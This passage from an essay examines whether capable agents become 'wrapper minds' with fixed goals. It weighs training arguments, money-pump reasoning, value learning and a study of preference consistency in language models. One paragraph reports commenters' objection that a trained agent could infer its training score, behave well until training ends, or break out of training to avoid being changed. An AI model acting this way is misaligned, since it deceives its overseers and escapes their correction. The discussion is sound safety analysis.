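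This is consistent with Hibbard's proof, which excludes environments that can read the agent's program, but it limits what the proof can show about a machine whose developers inspect it. The paperclip maximiser in the story also isn't strictly a wrapper mind, because it can rewrite its own goal. To build a true wrapper mind, a designer would have to remove that ability, which could leave the agent with fewer paperclips.

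### Whether training produces a fixed goal

Thane Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper Minds* that training pushes agents towards the wrapper structure. Suppose a training process scores an agent with some function *R* and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score. Any goal other than *R* will sometimes distract the agent and lower its score. If the training situations are varied enough, the process should eventually weaken every such goal.

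He also gives a reason to expect a planner at the top. An agent with limited memory can't store a separate habit for every situation in a very varied world, so it needs a way to form new habits as it goes along. The part that forms them would have to aim at *R* to be useful in training. It would also have to control the old habits so that it could suppress any that stopped working.

Commenters on the post object that training scores only the agent's behaviour. An agent that wanted something else could work out what *R* was, act accordingly until training ended, and score just as high. It could also explore less or break out of the training process to avoid being changed. One commenter thinks the argument risks becoming circular, because whenever training produces something else, a defender can answer that the situations weren't varied enough.

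Turner's argument that trained agents need not value reward also applies here. For example, a network may learn to move right whenever it detects a circle, because this earned reward. Its decisions then depend on circles, and calling this an imperfect attempt to maximise reward is misleading. The part of an agent that forms new habits needn't control the rest either. Existing habits might activate it in an unfamiliar situation, store what it produces, and keep operating as before.

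Ruthenis agrees that real training only approximates his ideal and that the resulting goal may differ from *R*. He compares training with evolution and argues that an agent wouldn't escape training's influence as soon as it could plan, since early humans remained under natural selection for most of their history. He also accepts that people aren't wrapper minds, though they can act like them for a while, for example when trying to earn their first million dollars.

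The argument gives a good reason to expect that training in varied situations will produce agents that can plan for themselves. It gives a weaker reason to expect those agents to keep one permanent goal, because an agent that plans well for whatever goal is currently active could score just as highly in training.

### Whether other agents turn into wrapper minds

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied to nostalgebraist that the usual argument doesn't require goals to be fixed at the start. Goals may begin unstable and become more stable, because an agent that keeps pushing in one direction has more influence on the future than one that keeps changing direction. The agent might modify itself to make its goals more stable, or training might make them so.

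Suppose an agent values only paperclips from Monday to Friday and only staples at weekends. It can make 1,000 objects a day, which would give 5,000 paperclips and 2,000 staples a week. But it spends each Friday hiding the wire from its weekend self, which spends each Saturday finding it, so it makes only 4,000 paperclips and 1,000 staples. Both selves would gain from a permanent compromise goal that kept the agent working all week.

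The example depends on each self caring about what happens while the other is in control. If the weekday self cared only about that day's paperclip-making, it would have no reason to hide the wire. Similarly, most eight-year-olds don't try to stop themselves from losing interest in spaceships. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for agents that already want their present goal to govern the whole future, and such agents are already close to being wrapper minds.

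Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent may even have a reason to add new goals. If it enters a field where its old values give little guidance, it may judge by those values that it should adopt a new one that helps there, as long as the new one doesn't interfere elsewhere. The participant compared this with moral philosophy, where somebody who can't choose a charity using their everyday rules might adopt a general principle to make that choice, then limit the principle when it conflicts with the rules.

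In his reply to nostalgebraist, Vladimir Nesov agrees that human values don't have the form of a wrapper mind's goal, and he thinks the first very capable machines may not have such goals either. But he expects that it will eventually be a good idea for people or those machines to build wrapper minds. The standard argument is that wrapper minds are best at achieving goals, so a civilisation that never built one would miss out on most of what it could do with the universe. When Alex Turner questioned this reasoning, Nesov said he had listed the standard reasons without endorsing all of them.

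An agent that followed this advice would have to write the paperclip function, putting its own changeable values into a form its successor could apply forever. A very capable agent might understand its own concepts well enough to succeed, but it would also have more to lose from a mistake. Another commenter, interstice, suggests that a mature civilisation could behave as though it had one utility function without containing a wrapper mind. Its members would bargain until they reached a stable agreement. Interstice expects this to be safer, because a small error in a single utility function could destroy everything of value, while an agreement among many agents might survive some errors in the agents' starting conditions.

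### The money pump

Another argument for fixed utility functions is that an agent without consistent preferences can lose money indefinitely. Suppose an agent prefers brass paperclips to plastic ones, steel to brass, and plastic to steel. It has a box of plastic clips and will pay $1 to swap any box for one it prefers.

| Trade | What the agent gives | What it receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
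| 1 | Plastic clips and $1 | Brass clips | $1 |
| 2 | Brass clips and $1 | Steel clips | $2 |
| 3 | Steel clips and $1 | Plastic clips | $3 |

The agent now has the box it started with and $3 less. If it started with $300, a trader could take it all in 100 rounds. This can't happen to an agent that gives each kind of clip a fixed number and always prefers the kind with the higher number, because if the first number is higher than the second and the second is higher than the third, the third can't be higher than the first.

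Millidge replies that the theorems behind this argument ignore how much computation consistency requires. The number of situations an agent might have to compare grows almost exponentially as the world gets more complicated, and keeping its preferences fully consistent soon becomes impractical. A trader also needs computing power to find a series of trades that exploits a mostly consistent agent. Millidge compares the demand for full consistency with the assumption in logic that anyone who accepts some statements immediately knows everything that follows from them.

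An agent can be consistent with little computation if it always applies the same simple function to the same description. Even a crude function that gives every outcome one number rules out cycles in its preferences. It is harder to ensure that an outcome gets the same number however somebody describes it, and that the numbers stay consistent when outcomes are uncertain. Real agents that think longer about some choices than others will not always manage this.

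Millidge also points out that an agent can stop trading with anyone who keeps taking its money. The agent in the table could notice after three trades that it had its old box back, and stop there, losing no more than $3. If it refused to take back any box it had already paid to give up, it would stop with the steel clips after paying $2. It could do either without deciding which kind of clip is best.

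An agent's preferences can also be consistent at any one time and still change later. An agent that ranked steel first this year and brass first next year would pay to switch each time, but somebody who buys skis at twenty and sells them at sixty hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The losses matter to the agent if it cares now about what it will own after its preferences change, a condition Bensinger's argument also needs.

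Avoiding losses doesn't require an agent to care about the whole world. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any person and never try to acquire more computers. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. The money pump therefore gives an agent a reason to remove cycles from its preferences, but not to keep the same preferences for ever.

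### An agent that learns what "paperclip" means

A reader called Darcey raised a hard case with nostalgebraist. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise paperclips but leaves it to learn from people what a paperclip is. The agent might learn that a paperclip is something people use to hold sheets of paper together, so it would need people and paper to keep existing. If people began to clip thicker stacks, it might make larger clips. Darcey thinks this would be a terrible design, because people could start calling something else a paperclip and the agent would maximise that. It is less clear whether the agent is a wrapper mind.

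Darcey's agent resembles Dewey's value learner, whose changing opinions about what to value all follow from one fixed function of its history. In a simpler example from Miller and colleagues, an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false doesn't change its utility function when it finds a proof. By the strict definition, Darcey's agent is therefore a wrapper mind as long as nothing can change its instruction to find out what "paperclip" means and make as many paperclips as possible.

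Charlie Steiner, another reader, accepts this result and sees no problem in it. He argues that designers who want an agent's values to develop can program that development in. The agent will still be equivalent to one with a fixed goal, but the universe also follows fixed equations and things in it still change. Steiner's point weakens the objection that a wrapper mind can't grow, though designers still have to decide in advance which kinds of growth to allow.

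| What happens | What Darcey's agent does |
|---|---|
| People start to clip thicker stacks of paper | Makes larger clips |
| People start to call screws "paperclips" | Makes screws |
| People decide they have enough paperclips | Makes more, because the word still means the same |

The agent in the last row could fully understand people's reasons, but its instruction makes them relevant only as evidence about what the word means. An agent built to love spaceships, with a similar instruction to learn what spaceships are, could progress from a child's drawings to astronautical engineering, but it could not come to love disordered magnets instead, because no amount of learning would show that they were spaceships.

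Allowing the goal to change isn't enough to make an agent reasonable. Donald Hobson imagines a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. If a wrapper mind is defined narrowly, as one whose utility function can't depend on its observations, this agent isn't a wrapper mind, but it is no easier to reason with than one that makes paperclips for ever. Hobson argues that only a tiny share of the agents whose goals can change would respond to observations and moral arguments as people do. So nostalgebraist's hope for agents that can be persuaded depends on what makes their goals change.

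### Consistent preferences in language models

The debate over training is partly about what trained systems are like. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistent the preferences of 23 language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed each model two at a time. The model had to say which outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

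They then fitted a utility function to these choices. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more the model behaves as though it had one utility function.

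Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted functions predicted their choices more accurately. The researchers also looked for cycles like the one in the money pump. Pairwise choices among three outcomes can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Even this low rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles, because there are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500. A trader who tried sets of three at random would find a cycle after about 200 attempts on average. This suggests that finding inconsistencies may take less effort than Millidge expects, at least when the trader can query a model without limit. But many of the cycles may involve outcomes the model values almost equally, in which case each exchange would earn the trader little.

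*Utility Engineering* also tested whether the models treated preferences as a guide to action:

- In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. This also held when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a future election.
- The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models increasingly valued the starting situations by where they were likely to lead. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
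- The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest chose the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence that language models' preferences are not a random collection of answers. They fit the prediction that more capable systems become more consistent, but they don't show that the systems have a fixed goal. A model that has learnt to answer like a sensible person would also have few cycles in its preferences. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which might reflect similar training data as much as any general tendency of intelligent agents.

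The method also favours a single ranking. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers removes the effect of position, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between the two outcomes, even though it may not have considered them. Most questions were about stated preferences, and a model might choose differently if it had to give something up over a long task. The open questions come closer to real choices, but the model still only names an option and faces no consequences for getting it.

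To find out whether a model's goal is fixed, researchers would have to measure its preferences, give it new experience or further training, and measure again. They would also have to separate changes in its goals from changes in its beliefs. A paperclip maximiser would value a wire factory less after learning that the factory was about to close, even though its goal had stayed the same. A change in preference would be evidence against a fixed goal only if new information about consequences could not explain it.
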